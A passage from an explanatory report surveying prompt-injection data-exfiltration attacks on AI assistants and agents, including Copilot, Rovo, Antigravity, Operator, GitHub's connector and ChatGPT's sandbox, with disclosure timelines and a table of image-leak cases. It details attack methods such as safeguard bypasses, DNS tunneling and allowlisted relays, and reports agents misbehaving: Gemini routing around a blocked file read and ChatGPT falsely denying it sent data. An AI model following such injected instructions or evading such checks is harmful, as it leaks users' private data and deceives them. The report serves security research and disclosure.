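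The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork used the skill. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, because an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about once in every 20 sets of trials.

The same injection worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two models Cowork chose between automatically. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent documents, so it leaked more of them.

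PromptArmor treated the problem as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug. Sending the user a summary is harmless, and people expect Outlook and Teams to show pictures. Cowork's approval rule was based on who would receive the message, but the leak depended on which servers the recipient's application would contact. PromptArmor also sent Microsoft a separate report of a flaw that let data leave Cowork's sandbox directly.

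Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, and a weekly review is an obvious one to automate. If a user scheduled one with the poisoned skill, they would get a new summary every week, and opening each summary would send the attacker links to the latest files.

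## How do an agent's own tools carry data out?

An agent with tools can send data out when the model makes a tool call to open a page, type into a form, post a comment or run code. The agent's software carries out the call, often on the vendor's servers. Attacks through images, link previews or diagrams instead rely on the program that displays the answer to request an address the model wrote. The browser's Content Security Policy can't block a request made by the agent's software, just as it can't block one made for a link preview. The answer on the screen can look normal because the data may leave before the model starts writing it.

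When an agent fetches a page from an attacker's server, its software passes the page's text to the model, so the attacker can reply with more instructions. An image loaded in a browser doesn't allow this, because the user sees it but the model doesn't.

### Fetching a page in Microsoft's consumer Copilot

Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, can fetch and summarise web pages. The data security company Varonis has published two exploit chains that send data out through this feature.

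Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first, which starts when the victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site. The injection source is a parameter in the link, a named value in the address that can hold a ready-written prompt. Developers use this to save people typing, but an attacker can also write the prompt, which Copilot then runs in the victim's logged-in session.

Copilot usually refused to fetch an address merely because a prompt told it to, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before making the request. The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the task as a puzzle that required Copilot to work out an address and open it. The second safeguard covered only the first request, so they told Copilot to make every request twice. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first attempt and sent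 it intact on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft had limited the check to the first request to save time.

After that, each page the attacker's server returned contained instructions for Copilot to send another piece of data: the time, the user's location, whatever Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. Each item fitted in an ordinary web address, and the attacker could keep requesting more. The original link would have revealed little about what was at risk, because the later instructions were on the server and the attacker could change them in response to what had already arrived. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab.

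TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. According to Varonis, the flaw did not affect customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the second chain, which Varonis reported in December 2025 and Microsoft patched on 18 August 2026. This chain also starts with a click on a Copilot link containing a prompt. An undocumented second parameter made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The researchers found this parameter by repeatedly asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically. One of its explanations included the parameter's name and a list of the protections that had supposedly disabled it.

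CoSnitch reached more private data than Reprompt because it used the apps that the victim had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot looked up who had sent the latest email, added that person's email address to the end of a URL and fetched the page to "summarise" it. In another, it retrieved a message containing a password in plain text. Varonis suggests that an attacker could encode the data in base64, partly because a filter that looks for passwords in outgoing requests may not recognise an encoded one. A related flaw let a web page change Copilot's memory of the user.

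| | Reprompt | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|
| Injection source | Prompt in a Copilot link | Prompt in a Copilot link, plus an undocumented parameter |
| Private data | Copilot's memory and past conversations | The same, plus connected mail, files and calendar |
| Outbound channel | Copilot's page fetch | Copilot's page fetch |
| Microsoft's patch | January 2026 | 18 August 2026 |

The two chains therefore use the same outbound channel and mostly the same injection source. The dates don't show whether CoSnitch got around the January patch, because Varonis reported CoSnitch before the patch came out. Varonis also doesn't say in its account whether anyone repeated the attack afterwards or whether the patch blocked any part of it.

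The two accounts also differ on what the link's prompt parameter does. In the Reprompt account, it was enough to run the prompt, but in the CoSnitch account it only fills in the chat box, and the user has to press Enter unless the link includes the second parameter. Microsoft may have changed this between the two rounds of testing, but Varonis doesn't explain the difference.

### Two attacks on Atlassian's Rovo

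Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks and faults, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its AI assistant, Rovo, searches both and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Two security companies published attacks on Rovo within three days of each other in August 2026.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user finds a guide to managing a backlog, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help organising some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the user wanted, but then follows instructions hidden in the guide. It adds what it found to the attacker's web address and opens that address, which sends the data to the attacker. A user who returns to the chat later sees suggested changes to the tickets but no sign that Rovo opened the address.

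PromptArmor blames the tool that opens web pages, which had no protection against opening an address that the agent had composed. Such an address could contain anything the model has read. An address that the user typed, or that came from an ordinary search result, is unlikely to contain private data because it existed before the model read that data.

The attack also worked when an organisation had switched off web search for Rovo. The setting removed Rovo's ability to search but left its tool for opening results, and Rovo doesn't need to search when an attacker supplies the address. An administrator who saw that web search was off could easily have believed that Rovo no longer contacted outside websites. The Hacker News (2026) points out that Atlassian doesn't say on its page about the setting whether the setting covers an address that the assistant composes and fetches.

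PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. The objection is fair for the demonstration, but PromptArmor says the same instructions could arrive in a support ticket, which would need no upload.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes the other attack, which works much like Reprompt. One click on an Atlassian link puts the attacker's prompt into Rovo's chat. The researchers asked Rovo what tools it had and chose ResearchAgent, which can browse several websites in a row without further instructions. They needed few tricks to get past Rovo's safeguards and didn't have to repeat any requests.

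*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker's entry for the flaw on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, lists a $6,000 reward and gives a slightly different account of how the data left. According to The Hacker News' summary of the entry, the prompt made Rovo put a private API key from Confluence into the address of an image and fetch the image. ResearchAgent may have fetched it, in which case both accounts are right. But if the chat window loaded the image, the flaw belongs with the display attacks and needs a different repair.

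Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026. PromptArmor had reported its attack on 23 May. After two follow-ups went unanswered, it published the attack on 5 August and said Rovo was still vulnerable. The July fix therefore probably did not change the page-opening tool, although neither disclosure addresses this directly. The Hacker News could not confirm the tool's status after 5 August.

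### Agents that browse and type

Some agents control a whole web browser, so they can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. A Content Security Policy doesn't help much here either, even though a browser makes the request, because the chat window's policy limits what that window may load and the agent opens a different page.

Antigravity is a Google code editor in which Gemini models do much of the programming and a second agent operates a browser. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a programmer asks Gemini to follow an online guide to connecting some accounting software. Halfway down, the guide contains instructions in one-point type to collect code and login details for use with an invented tool that would supposedly help with the job. Willison (2025) wrote about the attack on 25 November.

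Programmers often keep passwords and keys in a separate file and set their version control software to ignore it. Antigravity's default settings barred Gemini from reading files on that ignore list. When this blocked its file-reading tool, Gemini printed the file's contents with a terminal command instead. It then used a short Python script to encode the code and login details so they could be included in a web address, and told the browser agent to open that address.

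The browser agent had an allowlist of sites it could visit, which could have stopped the attack at that point, but Google's default list included a public request-logging site. Anyone can create an address on that site and read every request sent to it. Developers use such sites to test their own software, which may be why Google added it. An attacker can use one to collect stolen data without running a server.

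The programmer might have noticed if Gemini had asked for approval. PromptArmor used the recommended settings, which let Gemini decide when to ask. Antigravity also encourages people to run several agents at once and check on them occasionally. The attack required the user to have turned on the browser tools, but PromptArmor says it found three other ways to get data out without them.

Google's setup screens already warned users that data theft was possible. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google knew about the problem, and published its findings without first reporting them to Google. Its account therefore has no vendor confirmation or date for a fix.

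OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent, asked for the user's approval far more often, but typing rarely triggered a request. Its browser ran on OpenAI's servers, where users could log in to websites. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, Rehberger describes three protections he encountered while testing the agent. On some sites, Operator told him to watch what it was doing. It also asked questions in the chat before certain actions and sometimes stopped with a fuller warning when a task moved from one website to another.

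These protections usually appeared just before Operator did something that looked final, such as clicking a button to submit a form. Rehberger therefore built a page with no submit button that sent text to his server as Operator entered it. Many harmless pages also send text as it is entered, for example to offer search suggestions.

He put the instructions in a GitHub issue, a public bug report or feature request, and described his page as a tool for combining text. When he asked Operator to look into the issue, it opened the page, went to the settings of his test account on the forum Hacker News, copied the private email address and pasted it into the box. On the travel site Booking.com, the same method leaked a user's address and phone number. Typed text doesn't have to be part of a web address, so a page like this could collect much longer passages than an image request can.

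Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator*, describes the same gap. Operator asked for approval before submitting a form but not before filling one in. As with Copilot Cowork's messages, the approval rule covered a step that sounded risky, but the data moved at a different step.

Neither Rehberger's attacks nor OpenAI's defences worked every time. Operator once changed his GitHub status without asking, but he couldn't get it to do so again. About three weeks before publishing, he sent OpenAI the details. His demonstrations worked fairly reliably for the first two weeks after that, then stopped working. He didn't know what OpenAI had changed, and he expected that there were still other ways around the protections.

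### Writing where the attacker can read

An attacker doesn't need a server or a logging site if the agent can write somewhere the attacker can read. GitHub's connector for AI assistants, one of Willison's examples of the lethal trifecta, allowed data to leave this way in May 2025 because it could publish to public code repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the attack with a user who has several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The attacker files an issue on the game, complaining that its author deserves more recognition and asking for an "about the author" section based on the author's other repositories. The user then tells Claude, which is connected to GitHub, to look at the game's open issues.

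Claude read the private repositories and opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public one. The new text included the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The attacker could read it just by visiting the page, but so could anyone else, which is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants to keep the theft quiet.

The Claude Desktop application asks by default before each tool call, so an attentive user could have refused. But Invariant Labs notes that many people allow a tool permanently and then stop checking. Malicious calls are also hard to spot here, because reading repositories and opening pull requests are the connector's normal jobs. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, and the instructions were fairly simple.

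Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by changing its servers, because the connector's code works as intended and the fault is in how the agent combines its actions. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, since Claude could not have gone from the public game to the private projects, but it would also stop programmers from asking for changes that affect two repositories. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but the reasoning holds whichever software applies the rule.

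According to GitHub (2025), since August 2025 its hosted connector has scanned tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This should catch an agent that tries to paste a key into a public pull request, but it would probably have missed everything leaked in the Pacman demonstration, because salaries and private project names don't look like keys.

Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated an attack on Atlassian's connector for AI assistants that used a support ticket as both the injection source and the outbound channel. The demonstration used Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product, where customers outside the organisation can open tickets and read the replies.

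*Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack in which the attacker submits a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee uses an AI tool on the ticket, the tool follows the instructions with the employee's access to internal data, which the attacker lacks, and writes the results into the ticket. The attacker then reads the results there.

An allowlist that permitted only the company's own Atlassian site would not block any step in this sequence, because the data stays on that site and moves from a part the attacker can't read to one the attacker can. To block the theft, the software would have to track who can read each ticket and keep internal data out of any that an outsider can see.

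Willison's *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* describes work by the security company Zenity on another attack that begins with a stranger's support ticket. A customer's email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. A developer's coding agent, Cursor, reads the ticket, searches the code for a secret key and sends the key to an outside website. Blocking unknown websites would stop this attack but not the Cato one.

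Atlassian warns customers that models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions and that letting agents act for people through such connectors is inherently risky. The warning is sensible, but a support team can't ignore tickets from strangers.

### Running code in a sandbox

ChatGPT can write and run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI runs the code in a container, a sandbox that cannot open ordinary connections to the internet. Two sets of findings from the security company Check Point show data leaving these containers through services they needed for their normal work.

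The first service was DNS, which translates a website's name into the numeric address computers use. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that code in the container could look up websites' names but couldn't connect to the sites.

A DNS lookup can carry data out because the query includes the name being looked up. An attacker who owns a domain can run the DNS server for it. Code in the container encodes data as a subdomain of that domain and looks up its address. The container sends the query to its usual DNS server, which passes it along until it reaches the attacker's server, where the attacker reads the data. The container never contacts the attacker directly, so a rule against outside connections doesn't stop the leak.

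Each DNS lookup holds much less data than a web address. A full name can have at most 253 characters, and DNS treats capital and small letters as the same, so base64 is unreliable. Base32 avoids that problem but carries only five bits per character, so a 1,500-byte email becomes 2,400 characters. If the dots and the attacker's domain leave room for 220 characters of data in each name, the email takes 11 lookups. A program can easily do the encoding and splitting, so the model doesn't have to write out a long address without mistakes, as it does for an image.

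In Check Point Research's demonstration, the attacker built a custom version of ChatGPT that acts as a personal doctor. The user uploads a PDF of laboratory results and describes some symptoms. ChatGPT gives an assessment, and the attacker's server receives it along with the patient's name. When the user asks whether the data was sent anywhere, ChatGPT says it wasn't. The attack could also start from a prompt the user copied from a website, perhaps one that promised to unlock paid features.

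When a custom version of ChatGPT sends data to an outside service, an approval window normally shows the user the destination and the data. No window appeared in this attack because, according to Check Point Research, the model treated the container as unable to send anything out, so it didn't classify the DNS lookups as a transfer that needed permission. DNS answers could also carry short commands back to the container, which gave the researchers remote control of it.

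OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The same weakness can affect any agent that runs commands, such as a coding agent, if its sandbox blocks web connections but still passes name lookups to the public DNS.

The second service was an internal store of software packages. Code often depends on packages that other people have written, and downloading them usually requires the internet. OpenAI gave the containers access to this store instead. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach the store and attach notes to the items in it.

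Check Point's researchers found that one account's container could read a note that another account's container had written moments earlier. Data too long for one note could be split across several. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes them calling the store a "shared clipboard". OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) dates Check Point's report to 8 September 2026.

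To steal data through the store, an attacker first leaves a task there in a note. The victim must then receive a prompt or shared conversation with an instruction for ChatGPT to check the store during its next answer. ChatGPT reads the task, carries it out with the victim's permissions and writes the result back as another note, which the attacker collects from an ordinary ChatGPT session. In the demonstration, ChatGPT took email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker within a single reply. No request went to an outside website, and the task never had to appear in the prompt the victim received.

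The victim saw a normal answer to the question. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only sign of the attack was a label beside the answer, and ChatGPT recorded that label after it had read the data. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the store out of service, which removed this route. Code still needs packages, though, so a replacement that several accounts can write to would have to keep each account's notes separate.

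One of the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot also got data out of a sandbox. Check Point's case may be more closely connected to real harm. According to medianet, Check Point says that it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that both cases began with the same internal service. The article doesn't explain what part the store played in the breach, so this is not evidence that anyone used the notes to steal another ChatGPT user's data.

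## Why did the same image flaw appear in so many assistants?

Agents have different tools, but researchers kept finding the image flaw in nearly the same form. In June 2025, Rehberger had Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, visit a web page he had made long before for another demonstration. The old page happened to work, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*. It asked the AI to "back up" the conversation by displaying an image, and Amp sent the conversation to his server.

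The flaw didn't depend on the model either. The products in the table below used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Every product leaked data through an image except Amazon Q, which leaked it through a link that the user had to click.

Most of the dates come from Rehberger's posts on Embrace The Red, and the rest from security companies and Willison. "By" means that the vendor confirmed the fix, or someone wrote about it, on that date, so the flaw may have been fixed earlier.

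| Product | Injection source | Reported | Vendor's response | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (web) | Pasted text, later web pages | Early April 2023 | "Won't fix" at first | December 2023, in part |
| Bing Chat | Web page | 8 April 2023 | Accepted | By 15 June 2023 |
| Claude (web) | Uploaded file | 12 July 2023 | Accepted | 26 July 2023 |
| Azure OpenAI playground | Pasted text | 24 July 2023 | Accepted | 13 September 2023 |
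| Google Vertex AI studio | Pasted text | 30 August 2023 | Accepted | By 19 October 2023 |
| Google Bard | Shared Google Doc | 19 September 2023 | Accepted | By 19 October 2023 |
| Google Colab AI | Pasted text | 29 November 2023 | Accepted, no reward | January 2024 |
| Writer.com | Web page | 29 November 2023 | Not a security issue | By 18 December 2023 |
| Amazon Q for Business (link) | Uploaded file | 4 December 2023 | Accepted | 29 December 2023 |
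| Google NotebookLM | Uploaded document | 4 December 2023 | Accepted | 18 April 2024 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (VS Code editor) | Code file | 25 February 2024 | Accepted | By 12 June 2024 |
| Google AI Studio | Uploaded file | By August 2024 | Gave no date for a repair | August 2024 |
| Claude (iOS) | Not stated | Not stated | Accepted | By 17 December 2024 |
| Grok (in X's iOS app) | Image | Late 2024 | Closed as "Informational" | December 2024, in part |
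| GitLab Duo | Code, comments, proposed changes | 12 February 2025 | Accepted | By 22 May 2025 |
| Amp | Web page, code comment | 14 June 2025 | Accepted | Quickly, no date given |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (github.com) | Hidden comment on a proposed change | Found June 2025 | Accepted | By 14 August 2025 |
| Continue | Code file, web page | 20 August 2025 | Accepted | 21 August 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot Chat | Online article | 15 October 2025 | Not a vulnerability | Closed without repair |
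| Google Antigravity | Code file | November 2025 | Intended, then a known issue | Not by 25 November 2025 |
| Superhuman | Email | Not stated | Accepted | By 12 January 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Downloaded skill file | By May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

Rehberger reported 15 of these 22 cases, sometimes with others. The table leaves out assistants that passed the same test, so it can't show what share of products had the flaw.

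### ChatGPT: eight months to a partial repair

OpenAI regarded displaying images as a feature, and Embrace The Red reported in July 2023 that the company's position was "won't fix". Meanwhile, OpenAI added plugins, web browsing, a tool for running code and custom versions of ChatGPT that outsiders could build. These gave attackers more places to plant text and more data to take.

In December, Rehberger demonstrated a custom version of ChatGPT that stole conversations from a consenting victim. The next day, he noticed that the web app now checked with OpenAI's server whether an image's address was safe before displaying it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the change.

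Some images from unknown sites still loaded. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed the check. An attacker could still slowly spell out a short text, one request per character, from a limited set of characters. Rehberger couldn't work out why the image for "a" passed and the one for "d" failed, because OpenAI hadn't published its rule. The iOS app had no check. Willison called the fix half-baked and contrasted it with a plain block on outside images.

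TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw* reported that Rehberger got no response when he tried to alert OpenAI. But his own post mentions lengthy discussions with the company in April, so OpenAI had evidently known about the flaw for more than eight months.

Tenable told OpenAI in December 2024 about a way around the address check, and there was still no fix when Tenable published its findings (Tenable, 2025). ChatGPT was still displaying outside images with fixed addresses in May 2026, when Permiso published its tests.

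### Bard: a quick repair that nobody could inspect

In September 2023, Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. An attacker could share a Google Doc with someone who hadn't asked for it, then wait for Bard to read it.

Google's Content Security Policy for Bard already allowed images only from approved sites, but these included everything under google.com and googleusercontent.com. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger found a relay among them, meaning an approved site that an attacker can use to pass data on. The relay was Google Apps Script, which lets anyone run a small program at a Google address. His program copied whatever came after its address into a Google Doc that he could read.

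The planted text made Bard put the first 20 words of the conversation in an image address. Unlike other chatbots, Bard needed worked examples to put the words in the right place. Rehberger succeeded on his tenth attempt.

He reported the flaw on 19 September. A month later he asked about its status because he wanted to show the attack at a conference, and Google told him it was fixed. He couldn't tell how Google had fixed it. The security policy hadn't changed and Bard still displayed images, so he guessed that a filter now kept data out of the image addresses. Outsiders can read a site's security policy, because the site sends it to every browser, but they can test a hidden filter only by attacking it.

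### GitLab Duo: a sanitizer that kept images

GitLab is a code-hosting site like GitHub, and its assistant, Duo, runs on Anthropic's Claude. When a user asks about a page, Duo reads all of it, including text that strangers have posted. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reports that Duo followed instructions planted in comments, descriptions, source code and the notes that programmers attach to their changes. The researchers could make the instructions invisible on GitLab's pages by using the site's notation for mathematical formulas to write them in white.

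Duo can see whatever its user can see. In the demonstration, the victim asked an ordinary question about a file in a public project. Instructions in the file made Duo read a proposed change in one of the victim's private projects, convert the code to base64 and put the result in an image address. Legit Security says the same method could take a confidential report of an unpatched security flaw, which could be worth more to an attacker than the code.

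GitLab ran Duo's answers through DOMPurify, a popular sanitizer (code that removes dangerous parts of output), before displaying them. DOMPurify is good at removing scripts that would run in the reader's browser, but by default it keeps images, links and forms. Duo also displayed its answers line by line as the model wrote them, so the chat window could treat a piece of HTML as part of the page before enough text had arrived to show that it was only quoted code.

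Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025 and published its account on 22 May, after GitLab had repaired it. GitLab's patch stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com. Willison reports that the new address check is called isRelativeUrlWithoutEmbeddedUrls. Judging by its name, it accepts addresses within GitLab's own site but rejects any that contain a second address, which would make it harder to use a GitLab page as a relay. GitLab said it had also dealt with the prompt injection, but Legit Security doesn't describe that change.

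### Loading images was the default

DOMPurify's default is reasonable for an ordinary website. A stranger's comment on a forum might include an image, but the comment has no access to the reader's private messages. An assistant that follows a stranger's instructions can look up those messages and add them to the image's address. A developer who put a standard display library into a chat window could therefore create the leak without making a programming mistake.

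Other cases fit this explanation. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents the user uploads. In Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, one customer on a company's customer list hides instructions in their profile, and NotebookLM sends out another customer's email address and code. Rehberger noticed that images also loaded in the document preview pane, apparently without any query to the model.

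Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini models, had no Content Security Policy in August 2024. Rehberger had written about an image leak there before. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* describes how he got data out again by asking for an HTML image instead of a Markdown one. He couldn't tell whether an earlier fix had stopped working or had never covered HTML. In his demonstration, someone uploads staff performance reviews, and one employee's file makes Gemini summarise every review in 60 words and send each summary out with its own image.

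Image loading may also have looked harmless when developers first allowed it. In 2023, neither the Azure playground nor Google's Vertex AI studio could fetch outside content, so a victim had to paste in the attacker's text. Rehberger rated both flaws medium, and Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that Google judged the impact high but the likelihood low.

Google's Colab AI, an assistant for people who write code in online notebooks, began the same way. Rehberger reported its image leak anyway because he expected Google to start giving the model the notebook's contents. Google later did so, after fixing the leak.

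Someone at Google may have already seen the risk in Colab. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* quotes standing instructions for the model not to display images. Rehberger bypassed them with a short prompt.

Defaults don't explain every row in the table. Bard, the writing assistant Writer.com, the email application Superhuman and the GitHub website all had policies that blocked most outside images. But each policy approved something an attacker could also use, and the data left through it. Writer.com approved a whole content delivery service, where anyone can host files. Superhuman approved the Google site that hosts online forms.

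### Each client needed its own repair

A company may have a website, a phone app and an editor extension, each with its own code for displaying answers, so fixing one can leave the others exposed. ChatGPT's address check didn't protect the iOS app because, unlike the web app, it didn't send the request to OpenAI's server. Rehberger suggested moving the whole check to the server so that every client would benefit. He guessed that OpenAI had put the check in the client so that answers could keep appearing as the model wrote them.

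Anthropic repaired Claude's website within two weeks of Rehberger's report by making it load an image only after the user clicked "Show Image". Rehberger considered the repair imperfect, but it stopped the automatic leak. Almost 17 months later, in December 2024, he announced that Anthropic had fixed an image leak in Claude's iOS app. His announcement, which Willison quotes, doesn't give the date he reported that leak, so the gap doesn't show how fast Anthropic responded.

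Rehberger's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* reports that the chatbot leaked data in the X app for iOS but not in the web version. The separate Grok app for iOS, which xAI released in January 2025, had the same leak. A phone app that displays answers with its own code has no browser to enforce a Content Security Policy, so it has to check image addresses itself.

GitHub Copilot Chat also needed more than one repair. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes the leak in the extension for the code editor VS Code, where images had apparently stopped loading by June 2024. A year later, a researcher got private code out of the version on github.com by using GitHub's own image service to get past the site's security policy. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that GitHub then turned off images in Copilot Chat completely.

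In its summary of a Copilot report, GitHub attributes the leak to insecure handling of output in its own "client interfaces". The summary appears in Vulners' *Source Code and data exfiltration via Github Copilot*.

### Repairs stayed inside one product

Google and Microsoft account for 12 of the 22 rows, counting GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Both companies had fixed the flaw in one product before researchers found it in others.

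Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June 2023 that it had fixed the flaw in Bing Chat. The fix was a security policy that limited images to a few Bing addresses. Rehberger later dated the policy to May. Less than six weeks after Microsoft's message, he reported the same flaw in the Azure playground, where the fix was to add a space to the Markdown. Neither fix could protect other products, because a security policy covers only the site that sends it and the added space was specific to the playground.

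Microsoft 365 Chat used a third method. It replaced addresses with a notice that it had removed them for privacy, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*. Amazon fixed its own assistant in much the same way.

Some knowledge of the flaw did spread. When Rehberger reported the VS Code leak in February 2024, GitHub confirmed it within two weeks and said it was already tracking the problem, but the repair took until about June. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* listed five earlier products with this kind of leak.

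The flaw may have come back in the same product. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes an image leak, which Checkmarx reported in October 2025, in what it calls Microsoft Copilot Chat. The demonstration took an API key from a developer's environment, and Microsoft's reply discussed whether users trust the code they run. These details suggest the product was the VS Code extension, but Checkmarx doesn't say so outright. One of the three ReLeak routes that Microsoft closed in autumn 2026 also used an image, in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

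Google's responses varied more. It accepted the Vertex AI report in 22 minutes, paid a reward and stopped that product from displaying links and images. It fixed the similar Colab flaw without paying a reward. The NotebookLM fix took 136 days. Rehberger said that Google had assessed, fixed and rewarded similar findings differently.

Checkmarx reports that Gemini's sanitizer blocks images from outside addresses. But Google's code editor Antigravity, released in November 2025, loaded them. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, another AI editor, whose code Google had licensed non-exclusively for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported the image leak to Windsurf in May 2025. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes how a comment planted in a code file made Antigravity read a file of secrets and send them out in an image address.

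In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) found further signs of shared code, including internal names that refer to Windsurf's coding agent. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* lists loading outside images without an allowlist among the product's risks.

### Some vendors didn't consider it a flaw

xAI first told Rehberger that it couldn't reproduce the Grok leak, then said that it had no practical impact. It closed all his reports as "Informational". His original attack had stopped working by then, but he found another version, which leaked data on the first try for three volunteers.

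Rehberger accepted that the severity was open to debate. Grok had few tools, and the name and handle in its standing instructions were hardly secret on a social network. But the attack also took the user's chat messages and IP address, so the claim of "no practical impact" is difficult to defend. A day or two after he published, xAI changed Grok so that the first image address in an attack could no longer include the chat history or username, but Grok still loaded images from outside sites. In August 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported another way to steal Grok chats, which still worked although xAI had known about it since June.

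A researcher who uses the name p1njc70r reported Antigravity's image leak, and Google called it intended behaviour. Google then published a list of known issues that included data theft through prompt injection, and said it was working on fixes. Willison (2025) notes that the listing made such reports ineligible for rewards. Google's two replies seem inconsistent, since companies don't normally fix behaviour they intended. Rehberger guessed that Google's security team had been unprepared for the launch.

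Microsoft gave the fullest reasons when it closed Checkmarx's report on 4 November 2025. It wrote that the attack needed several actions outside the default setup, didn't work reliably in every environment and triggered warnings. It also assumed that users review and trust the code they run. Microsoft still passed the report to its engineers so they could consider making the behaviour clearer to users.

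The argument about trusted code makes sense for an attack that starts from a project the user chose to open. GitHub Copilot's maker used this argument in 2025 when it declined to fix a prompt injection hidden in a file's name, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. The argument is less convincing for Checkmarx's attack, because those instructions can come from an online article. Microsoft's other objections are harder to judge. Checkmarx doesn't list the settings it used, and admits that getting the agent to read the attacker's page can be complicated.

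Checkmarx also reported that Gemini could still leak data through a link the user clicks. Google closed that report in four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said the risk wasn't severe enough to track as a security bug. Checkmarx found the answer acceptable but wanted Google to warn users.

Writer.com replied in December 2023 that it didn't consider the leak a security issue because real customer accounts couldn't open websites. If that was correct, customers were safe from the demonstrated attack, which started from a web page. The leak was still closed within two weeks.

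Disagreements like this account for some of the longest waits. Ten of the accepted reports give exact dates for the report and for either the repair or its confirmation. Among these, the shortest gap was one day, for the coding assistant Continue. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* says the developers added a confirmation step before outside images load. The longest gap was 136 days, for NotebookLM, and the median was about 50. ChatGPT got a partial repair after more than eight months, and Microsoft closed the Copilot Chat report without a repair.

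Publicity often sped up repairs. Google repaired NotebookLM within days of Rehberger's post, after more than four months without a fix. Writer.com's leak was gone three days after Willison wrote about it, and Slack patched the link version of the flaw in Slack AI within hours of PromptArmor's announcement. Google's security team had given no date for repairing AI Studio, so Rehberger tagged Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on the product, in a public post on X. Within 24 hours, AI Studio was displaying image tags as plain text.

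## Are there fewer outbound channels than injection sources?

The 22 cases in that table can't show that images are an unusually common outbound channel, because nearly all of them were chosen for leaking data through an image. A better test is to take attacks that somebody else collected and record, for each one, where the instructions came in and how the data left.

The count below includes eight kinds of outbound channel and ten kinds of injection source, so the totals are similar. But half of the attacks use one channel, the remote image, while the most common source, the web page, accounts for less than a quarter.

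### The sample

Willison tagged 45 blog posts "exfiltration-attacks" between April 2023 and July 2026. The count includes every exploit chain against a real product that these posts describe, and each chain is coded once for its injection source and once for its outbound channel. An attack that appears in two posts counts once. Where a post omits the source or channel, that detail comes from another published account of the same attack.

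Thirty of the posts supply 32 chains, and another 14 supply none. Those 14 are mostly essays, notes on other people's work and follow-ups to known attacks. The count excludes hypothetical attacks and Willison's tests on his own software, such as the link-based theft from his database plugin (Willison, 2023, in *Prompt injection*).

The last post, *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), gives one-sentence summaries of 15 disclosures that Rehberger published in August 2025. Most of the summaries don't give an injection source, so the main count leaves them out too.

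| Posted | Product | Injection source | Outbound channel |
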